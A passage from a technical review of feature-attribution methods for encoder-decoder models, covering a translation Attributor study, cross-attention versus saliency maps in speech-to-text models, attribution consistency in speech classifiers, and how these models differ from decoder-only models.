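They also trained a small transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each teacher's maps from the source sentence and its translation. They measured how often it found the three highest-scored source tokens for each output token. The student's BLEU was higher with methods whose top tokens the Attributor found more often, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 across the eight methods.

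The Attributor produces its maps with a softmax over attention scores, so attention maps should be among the easiest for it to reproduce. It also has to predict maps from the text alone, without access to the teacher's weights. That makes unusual teacher behaviour, such as relying on an irrelevant word, harder to predict than ordinary correspondences between words, yet a developer looking for a fault needs to know about such behaviour. The test may therefore favour attention-like maps whether or not they are faithful. Gradient maps could also be hard to predict because they are noisy, which would be a real defect, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

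Some of the gap may come from how the study computed the gradients. Layer gradient × activation differs from gradient × input only in the layer where it is applied, but it gained about four more BLEU points on German with Marian-MT. Attention and Value Zeroing also score positions in the encoder's output, while the other methods trace influence back through the whole encoder. All the gradient methods used vector norms, which keep noise and discard signs. The study didn't include SmoothGrad, which made a large difference in the alignment test.

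Giving the student maps only during training would remove most of the leak, because the student would then translate new sentences without any hint about the answer.

### Speech

A speech-to-text model turns a recording into a transcript or a translation. Its input is usually a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. Developers often use cross-attention weights to estimate when each word was spoken. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examines how well these weights show which parts of the recording matter, using English and Italian models with 125 to 878 million parameters.

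Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with saliency maps computed by perturbing the input, not from gradients. *SPES* (2024) introduced this method, which groups similar parts of the spectrogram, sets random groups to zero and measures how much the next-token distribution changes. Papi and colleagues repeated this 20,000 times per recording. They then reduced each map to one score per time step, the highest value across frequencies, so that it could be compared with cross-attention.

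In the smallest model, the correlation between cross-attention and the input saliency maps was 0.11 in the first decoder layer and 0.59 in the last. For the larger models, the correlations averaged over all layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the language and task. They rose to between 0.52 and 0.75 when Papi and colleagues used saliency maps for the encoder's output, which is the input to cross-attention. Papi and colleagues attribute the increase to context mixing, in which the encoder combines information from different moments, so each position in its output no longer represents a single moment of sound.

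Papi and colleagues mistakenly describe these correlations as shares when they say that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance. The usual measure of shared variance is the squared correlation, which is roughly 24% to 40% for the input maps and 27% to 57% for the encoder maps. The agreement is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The comparison measures how well cross-attention agrees with the saliency maps. It measures faithfulness only if we assume that the saliency maps are right. Under that assumption, every difference is an error in attention, but differences could also come from errors in the saliency maps or from reducing them to one score per time step. Another weakness of both methods is that their maps don't depend on which token we ask about, in the saliency method's case because it measures changes in the whole next-token distribution.

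A deletion test gives some independent support. Papi and colleagues set the highest-scored parts of the recording to zero in steps of 5% and measured the errors in the smallest model's transcript. The test's score, out of 100, is higher when errors appear sooner.

| Map | Deletion score |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency, one score per time step | 52.9 |
| Saliency, full spectrogram | 91.3 |

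Most of the gap between cross-attention and the full saliency map comes from lacking frequency information, since the saliency map's score falls to 52.9 without it. The test also favours the saliency maps because they too are made by setting parts of the spectrogram to zero. There is no score for a random order, which might do quite well because short silences scattered through a recording could damage many words at once.

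The detailed maps took about 27 hours to compute on one graphics processor for the smallest model and six to eight days for the largest, whereas the models produced their transcripts and attention weights in minutes. Gradients would take much less computation, but Papi and colleagues didn't test them.

Evidence on gradient attributions for speech comes from classifiers. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained the same model nine times from different random seeds to identify speakers, their gender or the intent of a command. The trained models agreed on nearly every answer, but their attribution scores agreed much less. For most tasks, even with integrated gradients, generally the most consistent method, two models shared at most half of their top 20% of scores, compared with the fifth expected from random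 scores.

The maps were consistent only for whole-word removal on the command task, where particular words determine the answer. Shen and colleagues measured consistency, which differs from faithfulness because equally accurate models may rely on different cues. Still, the low agreement is a reason to test a fine-grained saliency map of speech before treating it as correct.

### Differences from decoder-only models

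An encoder-decoder model receives its source separately from the output prefix, which makes some experiments cleaner. Xu and Durrett could remove the entire article and leave the prefix untouched, because the summarizer had learned its task in training. Removing the prompt from a decoder-only model usually removes the instructions too. The separation also lets researchers directly compare the source's and prefix's shares of the attribution. BART's pretraining included restoring masked text, so a mask is a less unusual replacement for a word in BART than in a GPT-type model.

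In encoder-decoder models, cross-attention weights take less compute to obtain than gradients and cover only the source. Self-attention in a decoder-only model divides its weight between the prompt and the generated prefix. But cross-attention weights refer to positions in the encoder's output, where each position already mixes in context from others. Gradients can reach the input tokens themselves, though they must pass through every encoder layer to do so.

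The alignment test, Tuckey and colleagues' deletion test and the speech comparison do not include random attribution. Among the faithfulness tests here, only Xu and Durrett's includes it, and their results cover single tokens from one BART summarizer. Tuckey and colleagues tested maps averaged over a long output, but they used relevance propagation instead of gradients and compared the top-ranked words only with the bottom-ranked ones.
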